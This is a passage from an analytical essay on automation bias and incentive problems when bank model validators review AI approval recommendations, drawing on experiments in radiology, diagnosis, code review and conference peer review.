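Here κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is present, R is the time to repair it, and c is the time lost if it gets through. Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q / threshold). Lijo's illustrative values of 5, 10 and 600 minutes for κ, R and c put the threshold at 0.85 percent. The same numbers in hours are closer to the scale of a validation and give the same threshold.

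For the AI that finds 80 percent of defects, with 4.8 percent of its approvals wrong, the recommended checking time is about 8.6 hours per approval, and the validator catches 82 percent of the AI's misses. For an AI that finds 95 percent of defects, the recommended time falls to 1.9 hours and the catch rate to 31 percent. About 0.7 defective models per 100 get through in both cases, so the better AI saves the validator almost seven hours per approval but does not reduce the bank's exposure.

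That validator is unbiased, yet the catch rate on defects the AI missed has fallen by more than half. The catch rate is still the right measure of how much independent challenge remains, but a low rate shows bias only if the validator checked too little, given the AI's true error rate and the consequences of missing a defect.

Over-trust does meet that test. A validator who believed that the weaker of these two AIs erred a tenth as often as it did would check nothing. This would save about nine hours per file but cause later damage to the bank equivalent to about 23 hours. In Lijo's calculation, the loss from over-trusting by a factor of ten can be almost five times the loss from under-trusting by the same factor. Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers that checked figures in AI drafts. A reviewer given an error rate ten times too low checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a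 wrong one through in 22.5 percent of drafts, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment supports the calculation but gives no evidence about people.

Deference can also be rational for the validator but bad for the bank. The bank loses the 600 hours, and the validator may bear only a small part of that loss. If the validator's share is equivalent to 60 hours, the threshold rises to 10 percent, and checking an AI with an error rate of 4.8 percent is no longer worth the validator's time. Correcting the validator's beliefs about the AI would not help, because they are already accurate. The bank would have to change the validator's incentives, which the US agencies dropped from their definition of effective challenge in April 2026.

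### Why a better AI weakens the incentive to check

The better the AI is, the less a validator gains from checking its approvals. If the AI finds 80 percent of defects, a validator who catches 70 percent of those it misses will find one defect for every 30 approvals checked. If the AI finds 95 percent, the same validator will have to check about 116 approvals to find one. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes a mathematical model by Dell'Acqua in which people with a very good AI have no reason to pay attention and fall "asleep at the wheel".

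Paying reviewers for results does not easily solve this. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider a reviewer whose output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error, as in the formula above. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the minimum pay that sustains a given effort grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Cutting the error rate from 20 percent to 5 percent therefore quadruples the minimum pay. More elaborate payment rules slow this growth but cannot stop it.

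Random spot checks have the same weakness, because the AI is right in most of the files a bank would sample. If the bank re-examined 21 of the 84 approved models, it would expect to find one defective model, so a validator who had signed off on all 84 without reading them would look right about 20 times out of 21. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the AI's output, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI makes errors of its own.

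The result extends work by Bastani and Cachon. According to Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, they found that a firm might rationally delay a better AI, drop human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. A bank can hardly drop human review if its supervisors expect individuals to provide effective challenge. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar problem when finance workers earn more if a project succeeds. A better machine makes success more likely even if the worker shirks, so motivating effort costs the employer more. This is only an analogy for validators, who should have no stake in whether a model passes, but their employer also sees the joint result of validator and AI more easily than the validator's effort.

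Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2020) modelled a decision-maker with limited mental capacity and found that even highly accurate machine input can increase effort rather than reduce it, particularly under time pressure or multitasking. A validator with too many files, who might previously have skimmed them all, might now find it worthwhile to pursue a few specific findings. This would improve the work on what the AI flagged, but it is less clear whether the validator would also look for what the AI left out.

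A better AI makes the validator and AI perform worse together only if the validator's deference increases enough. If an AI that finds 90 percent of defects replaces one that finds 80 percent, the AI's misses fall from four to two. But if the validator had been checking everything and now adopts 60 percent of approvals without checking them, the pair's misses rise from 1.2 to 1.44. The upgrade does harm once the validator adopts more than about 43 percent of approvals this way. Qi and Wang (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, using a richer theory in which workers divide limited effort among projects. If workers judge the AI accurately, a better AI improves the joint result because they can safely spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. If they overestimate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better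 AI lowers total performance.

### False alarms, time and loss of skill

The formula overstates the pair's performance because it assumes that validators uphold every correct flag. A sceptical validator who dismisses one in ten of the AI's 16 correct findings adds 1.6 missed defects, more than the 1.2 that remain after independent checking. But if the AI also wrongly flagged 10 percent of the 80 sound models, eight of its 24 flags would be false, and upholding every flag would needlessly delay eight models. Checking which flags are correct also takes time that the validator could spend on the approvals.

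The hours validators save on replication could reduce or increase the number of missed defects. Validators could spend them on the district study, which would lower m_H, or on reviewing more models. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. The same could happen at a bank whose developers used AI to build three times as many models. With 60 defective models instead of 20, and half the miss rate of the validator who adopts 60 percent of approvals, the bank would miss 4.3 defects instead of 2.88.

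The formula treats m_H as fixed, so its most serious omission over several years may be loss of skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a calculation in which people gain skill from cases they work themselves when the AI fails, and lose it through cases they leave to the AI. If they learn and forget at equal rates, staff must work 83 percent of cases themselves to keep their skill when the AI fails in 20 percent, and 95 percent when it fails in 5 percent. Working that many cases would eliminate most of the time savings. But the calculation assumes that people learn nothing from cases the AI got right, and a validator who rebuilds a sound scorecard surely learns something. Allowing for that lowers the required share, but the share still rises as the AI improves unless validators learn as much from checking correct work as from diagnosing a failure.

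If m_H rose from 30 to 50 percent, the pair would miss two defective models instead of 1.2, even with no deference. A bank could easily overlook such a small change. If the validator's skill had declined equally across all defects, the validator working alone would miss ten of the 20 instead of six, and the bank might discover the decline only when the AI was unavailable.

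## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Researchers can measure deference in an experiment because they know which advice is wrong. Participants usually judge cases one at a time, such as scans or loan applications, and see a machine's recommendation for each one. The researchers count how often participants follow the wrong recommendations.

The measured harm from wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose doctors diagnose 75 percent of cases correctly on their own, 85 percent with correct advice and 60 percent with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 15 points. A study that compared only correct and wrong advice would report a fall of 25 points, because it would also count the 10 points that correct advice adds. Many experiments on doctors make only this comparison, so they can overstate the harm.

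### Flight simulators and mammograms

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect and others with only the gauges. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than students without it. Many also followed its wrong prompts although the gauges contradicted them. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have.

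Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in specialists doing their ordinary work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Beside each scan they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten simulated ratings were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

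Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of scans correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Some of each drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion, but that alone can hardly explain why inexperienced radiologists fell to about 20 percent.

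Experience protected the radiologists less when the AI's error was reassuring. In their review, Romeo and Conti note that less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a risk category that was too high, but that radiologists at all levels missed problems about equally often. They also describe five experiments by Matzen and colleagues in which people searched images for objects. Participants noticed the AI's false alarms more easily than its missed targets. A wrong approval recommendation is also a missed target, so a validator's experience may help less with it than with a finding that the AI has invented.

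Romeo and Conti also summarize an experiment by Bond and colleagues (2018), in which 30 doctors read electrocardiograms. Half of the automated diagnoses were wrong. Incorrect diagnoses reduced accuracy from 85 to 42 percent among doctors in specialist cardiology training, and from 86 to 27 percent among the other doctors.

### Pathologists who judged the same images twice

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without AI help. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images again, this time with a working AI's estimates in view. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

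One common method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25 percent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected an error, and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues count those 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7 percent, which is within the range of 6 to 11 percent that they cite from other medical fields.

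That figure is hard to compare with the mammography results. The 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, and an expert could not show automation bias in those. The rate must have been higher among the estimates where bias was possible. But no group repeated the task without AI, and people who estimate by eye sometimes change their minds, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway.

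The AI still made the experts more accurate on average, even though the moves across the threshold did slightly more harm than good. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds per image. A bank could see the same pattern if an AI improved validators' estimates of a model's prediction error overall, but wrongly pushed a few of them below the level at which the bank rejects a model.

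Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring by modelling each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). An expert who first said 20 percent and then saw an AI estimate of 40 percent would end up near 30, on the other side of the threshold.

Moving that far towards the AI's estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, because averaging two estimates is sensible if they are independent and about equally good. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave advice an average weight of only about 30 percent, less than the 50 percent that averaging gives it. The experts also moved towards the AI, though less, when its estimate was worse than their own, which is better evidence of a problem. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, though, this is over-reliance only if the experts had enough information to recognize the bad estimates.

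Experts switched from right to wrong in 19 of 280 estimates with the ten-second countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. With so few reversals, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in their frequency. When experts did switch from right to wrong, their average error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without the countdown. The weight they gave the AI's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

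Experts with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in the estimates they made without it. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. If validators behave the same way, a bank should not take a validator's confidence in an AI-assisted report as a sign that they checked it independently.

### Doctors with faulty language-model advice

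A language model supports its diagnosis with a fluent argument, so its output resembles a draft validation report more closely than a number beside a scan does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

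The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but about 70 percent of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The group with error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the group with faulty advice.

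Those scores cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the whole gap arose in the three faulty cases, doctors lost about 28 points on each. The trial had no unaided group, so part of that loss comes from not getting correct advice, rather than from being misled. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced deference, only that doctors who had taken it were still vulnerable. The model's age matters less than usual because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but they would not necessarily be easier for doctors to spot.

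*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation in which radiology residents assessed breast images with a language model's estimate of the cancer risk. The researchers deliberately made the estimate wrong in half of the 300 assessments. Residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0 percent of assessments with a correct estimate and 67.3 percent with a wrong one. Their BI-RADS ratings were correct in 72.7 and 62.0 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Accuracy dropped significantly among early-stage residents but stayed stable among advanced ones. The advanced residents' result is more encouraging than that of the mammography study, in which even very experienced readers lost more than a third of their accuracy.

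*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulation in which incorrect AI recommendations made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than with no AI advice. Correct recommendations increased the chance of an accurate decision tenfold, presumably measured in odds. An AI that is usually right can therefore raise overall accuracy while causing errors that the same people would not have made alone.

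People may be able to tell that AI advice changed their minds without reliably knowing whether it improved their answers. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students worked through a diagnosis before and after using AI. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. A bank that asks validators whether its AI is useful could therefore get the same favourable answer from validators the AI helps and those it misleads.

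### Errors that take knowledge to find

Much of a validator's work is comparing statements with documents. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of that task. The researchers recruited 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong.

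Workers caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions to count, even though the rules were on every screen. A validator can find a wrong weight in the live scorecard by comparing two numbers, as with a swapped digit, but must understand the rules to tell whether a calibration test used the right group of borrowers.

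The 31 percent may owe as much to lack of knowledge as to deference. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but only someone who knew two methods of counting emissions from electricity could see why. Only 21 percent of workers judged the figure correctly, and most rejected it. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot separate deference from ignorance. The distinction matters to a bank because a validator who does not understand a method will miss its flaws whether or not an AI has approved it.

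Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, so that disagreeing took more effort. These workers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, but there was no difference in accuracy in a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics.

A validator who rejects an approval recommendation faces a similar burden, having to explain the objection. The result suggests that this burden discourages sound and unsound objections alike. Missing a defect usually harms a bank more than a needless objection does, because the defect can affect every loan made with the scorecard, while the objection delays the scorecard by some days.

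Workers who had expressed scepticism about AI in a separate survey caught more errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. It made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. By contrast, Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022) in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Three figures may be too few to build or destroy trust, and a validator will see far more recommendations.

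### Experts who resist advice

Romeo and Conti's 35 studies had 19,774 participants, 9,000 of them in a single experiment on identifying aircraft. Eleven of the studies were about healthcare and only three were about finance. In the finance study closest to banking, 40 university students evaluated loans with an AI, and those given background knowledge about lending relied less on its wrong predictions. In another, AI advice improved the investment decisions of 150 senior executives but led them to overestimate its reliability. The third used a financial cooperation game, in which participants followed advice labelled as AI even when it contradicted the information they had.

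Three of the reviewed studies found no general automation bias. Police officers, mental health practitioners and participants who decided whether to renew teachers' contracts tended to accept advice that fitted what they already believed and were more sceptical of other advice. The researchers concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, explained their results better than automation bias did.

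Confirmation bias would not be much better for a bank than automation bias. A validator who has approved five sound models from the same team would probably expect the sixth to be sound, and the AI's approval would confirm that expectation. A validator who already distrusts the developer's calibration note might well resist an AI that endorses it. Yet validators who say they are sceptical of AI advice may still rely on it. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which radiologists rated advice on chest X-rays as poorer when it supposedly came from an AI, but relied on it anyway.

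Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, make a broader case that experiments exaggerate the bias. They compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their real work. Where experts did tasks that matched their own work, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and the other four found none. (The breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the count contains a mistake.)

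Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no reason to care about the result do the minimum and accept what the machine offers. If they are right, validators should do better than most experimental participants, since they are specialists working on files that matter to their employer. But there are only seven studies, and they differ in more than their participants. The mammography and electrocardiogram experiments also gave professionals tasks from their own work, and both found large effects. Expertise and a stake in the result probably reduce deference, but the evidence does not show that they prevent it.

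Experts can also err in the opposite direction through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. In an influential study summarized by Beck and colleagues, Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms people overall. Medical Economics, a trade publication, reports that roughly 75 percent of studies on the subject find some aversion, and that it is strongest in highly trained experts such as doctors. Rosbach and colleagues cite evidence of the reverse, algorithm appreciation, from an experiment in which people gave an algorithm's advice a weight of about 45 percent, more than people usually give human advice.

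A randomized trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, shows that people can fail to benefit from good machine advice. Fifty doctors diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour, either with a language model and their usual resources or with the usual resources alone. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with the model scored a median of 76 percent and those without it scored 74, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, so doctors would have done much better by copying its answers.

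In Pakistan, by contrast, doctors followed enough bad advice to lose 14 points. The two results are compatible if doctors accept some advice and reject some but are not good at telling good advice from bad. The doctors in Pakistan also received finished recommendations, while those in the trial by Goh and colleagues had to question a model themselves. A validator with an AI approval recommendation also receives finished advice, and accepting it takes less effort than obtaining it would.

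Bank validators could develop this aversion too. A validator who once saw the AI flag a harmless coding difference as a defect might dismiss its next warning about a fault in the live system.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled experiments of this kind in a 2024 meta-analysis. For their 2026 update, in *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the results, and they checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses express differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination of human and AI performed better.

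| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, 370 effect sizes | 420 papers, 1,955 effect sizes |
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Combination compared with the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. But people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the update allow this second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

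*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, summarizes the 2024 results, which depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better. The combination usually outperformed both when people were better, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's own. Combining them led to losses in decision tasks and gains in creating content. The larger update, with almost entirely different studies, found the problem again. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 had shown no overall effect in either direction, a possible sign that the problem was fading.

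Results differed too much between experiments for either average to serve as a forecast for a particular validation team. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the 2024 analysis drew mostly on simple systems that preceded today's leading language models, and that nearly 98 percent of the variation in its results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The figure is still about 93 percent in the update, which covers newer systems. But the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of its AI systems are probably weaker than those banks can now buy.

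In many of these experiments, the person and the AI together did worse than the AI alone, which is impossible under the formula for the pair's miss rate. People must therefore have overruled correct advice often enough to outweigh the errors they caught.

Judging by the meta-analyses, bank validators probably miss fewer defects with a good AI than alone. The meta-analyses do not measure how often people catch defects that the AI misses, and that rate could be zero even where people with AI did much better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, although they present this as an association rather than a proven cause.

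### From a single judgment to a model file

Validators have weeks to review a file, while the pathologists had at most a few minutes per image. The extra time should help. Romeo and Conti describe experiments in which people moved further from the AI's suggestion when they had more time, and others in which people resisted wrong suggestions better when the task required logical reasoning. But the pathologists gave the AI a weight of 0.41 even without a countdown. Validators also have to divide their weeks across a whole file, which may contain hundreds of claims, and choose which ones to investigate. An approval recommendation can influence that choice before any checking begins.

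Validators also have to give written reasons, unlike most participants in these experiments. Writing out an argument can expose its gaps, but when an AI drafts the findings, it supplies the reasons too, and a validator who edits the draft may not work through the argument. Auditors may later read the report, and trials of accountability can test whether having to answer to someone makes people check more.

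In other respects, the experiments may understate the problem. The advice was wrong in 12 of 40 mammograms, three of six diagnoses and four of seven emissions figures. Participants saw so many errors that they had a fair chance of noticing that the machine was unreliable. In the earlier example of an AI that finds 80 percent of defects, fewer than 5 percent of its approvals are wrong, so a validator could read a dozen or more in a row without seeing a wrong one. People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

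Validators also get feedback more slowly than participants in experiments. Algorithm aversion seems to depend on seeing the machine fail, and a validator may wait a year or more for borrowers to default before learning that an approval was wrong. By then the vendor may have replaced the AI, and the validator may not connect the losses with the recommendation. If the AI overlooked a missing breakdown of acceptance rates by group, the defaults might never reveal it. Validators are therefore less likely than experimental participants to develop either excessive or justified distrust of the AI.

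Most of these experiments also told participants exactly what to judge. The radiologist had a scan to rate and the online worker had a figure to accept or reject, so they saw each wrong suggestion they needed to catch. An AI draft that omits the district study contains no wrong statement to reject, so people's accuracy on single prepared questions is weak evidence of how well they notice omissions.

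## Experiments on AI-assisted review of code, papers and audits

A model validator has to find what is wrong with a large piece of someone else's work, much as software developers do when they review code, scientists when they review papers, and auditors when they examine a company's estimates. Researchers have studied machine help in the other three settings. In some of these studies the reviewer starts from a finished AI review, which is close to the position of a validator who opens a file and finds the AI's findings already drafted.

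### Developers who start from an AI review

In a code review, one developer reads another's program before it goes into use and comments on its faults. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, to review short programs in which the researchers had planted 48 faults. Some faults only made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated passages or documentation that did not match the program. Others were errors of logic. For example, one program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16, an error similar to the wrong weight in the live scorecard.

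Developers worked under three conditions. In the first, they had no AI help. In the second, they received a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), which they could edit, cut or add to. In the third, the researchers wrote a review that covered every planted fault, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and presented it as the AI's own work. The researchers compared 24 reviews from each condition.

| | No AI | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
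|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Although the medians in the first row are equal, the developers who received ChatGPT's reviews found few additional faults themselves. The reviews already contained 42 percent of the planted faults on average. Developers working alone found half of the faults. If those given the reviews had also found half of the faults that ChatGPT missed, they would have finished at about 71 percent. They finished at 50 percent, which implies that they caught roughly one in seven of the faults ChatGPT missed.

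That is only a rough estimate of the catch rate on AI misses, because it combines an average with a median. The true rate would be somewhat higher if developers also deleted some of ChatGPT's correct findings. The faults ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find, in which case reviewers could not have been expected to catch 71 percent of them. The experiment was also small. In Tufano and colleagues' regression, the estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted fault is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

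Reviews that started from ChatGPT's review were longer and listed about four more issues than the manual ones. Two other developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the further issues that developers found on their own 1.8, and ChatGPT's further issues 1.6. For example, both raters considered ChatGPT's recommendation to add explanatory notes to a method minor. The raters agreed only modestly, although they gave ratings at opposite extremes to just 5 percent of issues. A bank that counted findings would have judged the AI-assisted reviews about 50 percent more productive, even though they contained no more of the most serious faults.

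The developers did not save time either. Reviews tended to take longer with the list, even when it was complete and correct, although the differences were too uneven to rule out chance. Reading and checking someone else's comments takes work. The developers' confidence ratings barely changed, so a bank could not have used them to tell which reviews had missed the most.

### Narrowed attention

Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers given an automated review concentrated on the places it flagged. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with ChatGPT's help as without it, but the reviewers with help commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those without. In one program, three unaided reviewers found eight issues in places that neither of the other two mentioned, while three reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review found three such issues.

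So an AI review made reviewers more alike, which matters to a bank that relies on a second reader. Two validators working separately on a scorecard file might each notice something the other misses, such as the segment with 45 defaults or the missing breakdown by group. If both start from the same AI draft, the second will probably add less.

A reviewer may read a passage carefully and have nothing to say about it, so commenting on fewer lines does not prove that these developers looked at fewer. But they also found few additional planted faults, as one would expect if they had searched less widely.

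Any prompt can steer a reviewer's attention, including one from a colleague. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 developers and students were more likely to find a bug in files they opened earlier, so reordering the files changed what they caught. In another experiment, by Spadini and colleagues, 85 participants reviewed code with or without a previous reviewer's comments. The comments helped them find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A list of findings can therefore draw attention to a kind of fault that reviewers would have missed, as well as away from one.

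Narrowed attention leads to errors of omission, as when the developers overlooked the base 8 error, which ChatGPT had not mentioned. The experiment shows much less about errors of commission, in which reviewers accept something false. Developers kept 89 percent of the issues that ChatGPT raised, but this is weak evidence of deference because most of those issues were probably valid, if minor. The researchers planted no false findings to test whether developers would reject them, and ChatGPT gave no overall verdict.

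The long review times are also evidence against plain laziness. These developers seem to have checked the items on the list with some care but searched little beyond them. A bank that tried to detect rubber-stamping by measuring validators' hours or how many AI findings they edit would have missed this problem.

### Newer evidence from code review

Later experiments have not settled how an AI review affects the search for serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, still cites only one controlled study, with these same results, to warn against over-trust. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026), a survey of people who review AI-written code, calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among these reviewers.

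In one large company trial, AI assistance reduced the time spent on code review. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 200 engineers, some of whom had an AI assistant comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must approve before they enter the program. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that, in what appears to be the same trial, reviews took 23 percent less time per request and 40 percent less per line of code. The company set out to measure review time, which also falls when reviewers check less. A bank running the same trial on validators would need to plant faults to tell whether they were working more efficiently or checking less carefully.

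Developers accept AI suggestions less readily in ordinary work than they did in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted 16.6 percent of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers. The two figures measure different decisions, because leaving a comment in a review requires no further work from the reviewer, whereas adopting a change means altering a program that has to keep working. Validators' decisions are closer to leaving a comment, since model developers must act on the findings.

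Reviewers do not seem to become careless just because they believe a machine produced the work. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers tracked practitioners' eyes as they reviewed Python code. Human developers had written all of the code before 2022, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated for some participants. The label did not change how closely participants scrutinised the code, but they took longer to review it.

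*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents in open-source projects, using 11,429 of their reviews over seven months. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. The rise in approvals could reflect better agents or reviewers learning which work to trust, but it persisted after adjustment for calendar time, the requests did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period.

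The study attributes the trend mainly to habituation under a growing workload. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the data do not show how many faulty changes passed review. If a bank tests its validators in the month it introduces the AI, it could find healthy scepticism that has worn off a year later.

### Conference reviewers and AI feedback

Several computer science conferences have tried AI in the peer review that decides which papers they publish. The stakes are higher than in an experiment with sample programs because the decisions affect careers. Real submissions contain no planted errors, though, so these studies can show whether AI changes reviews and scores but rarely whether reviewers catch more faults.

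*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in which AI commented on the reviewers' own work. The researchers randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system of five language models could point out vague criticisms, questions the paper under review already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The system never saw the reviewer's scores and was designed not to suggest new points.

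Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent of those not selected to receive it. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89 percent of the time. These reviews had all incorporated most of the feedback, so the 89 percent applies only to the most responsive reviewers. The feedback had no significant effect on the average change in scores. Acceptance rates were 32.3 percent with feedback and 30.8 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

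The AI used at ICLR therefore improved how reviewers expressed their judgments but did not change the judgments much. A bank could copy this arrangement by having validators write their findings first and then asking an AI which ones are vague or already answered in the file. That would protect the validators' independence, but it would not reveal a defect that neither the validator nor the AI had raised.

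Writing a judgment down first might make people cling to it. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) tested this in a randomized trial without AI. Some reviewers scored a paper and then received new information, while others had the information from the start. The first group's revised scores were no lower than the second group's, so the trial found no sign that reviewers had anchored on their first scores.

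In 2026, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave reviewers and authors a full AI review of every paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22,977 papers each received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Among the reviewers and senior committee members who responded to a voluntary survey, 13.8 percent said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6 percent said it had not.

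People are poor judges of what has influenced them, and there was no comparison group, so the true influence could have been larger. Still, the low figure is consistent with the AI having offered criticisms without a verdict. Almost half of the respondents agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and almost half that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Respondents also complained that it spent too long on minor issues, as ChatGPT had in the code experiment.

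Biswas and colleagues tested the AI separately on 783 errors planted in published papers, and it reported 64 percent of them. It did best on technical correctness, at 76 percent, and worst on errors about a paper's significance, at 45 percent. One stage of the system dealt only with significance and caught 53 percent of those errors, so some findings were lost between that stage and the final review. A validator who receives only the finished draft would not know that an earlier stage had detected an error missing from it.

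### Whether AI use shifts scores

*The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared reviews of the same papers and found that AI-assisted reviewers gave higher scores. When one reviewer working without AI gave a paper the lowest possible score of 1, a second reviewer's score was about 0.45 points higher if that reviewer used AI. But reviewers chose whether to use AI, and the study relied on detection software to estimate which ones did. Reviewers in a hurry may both use AI more and give higher scores.

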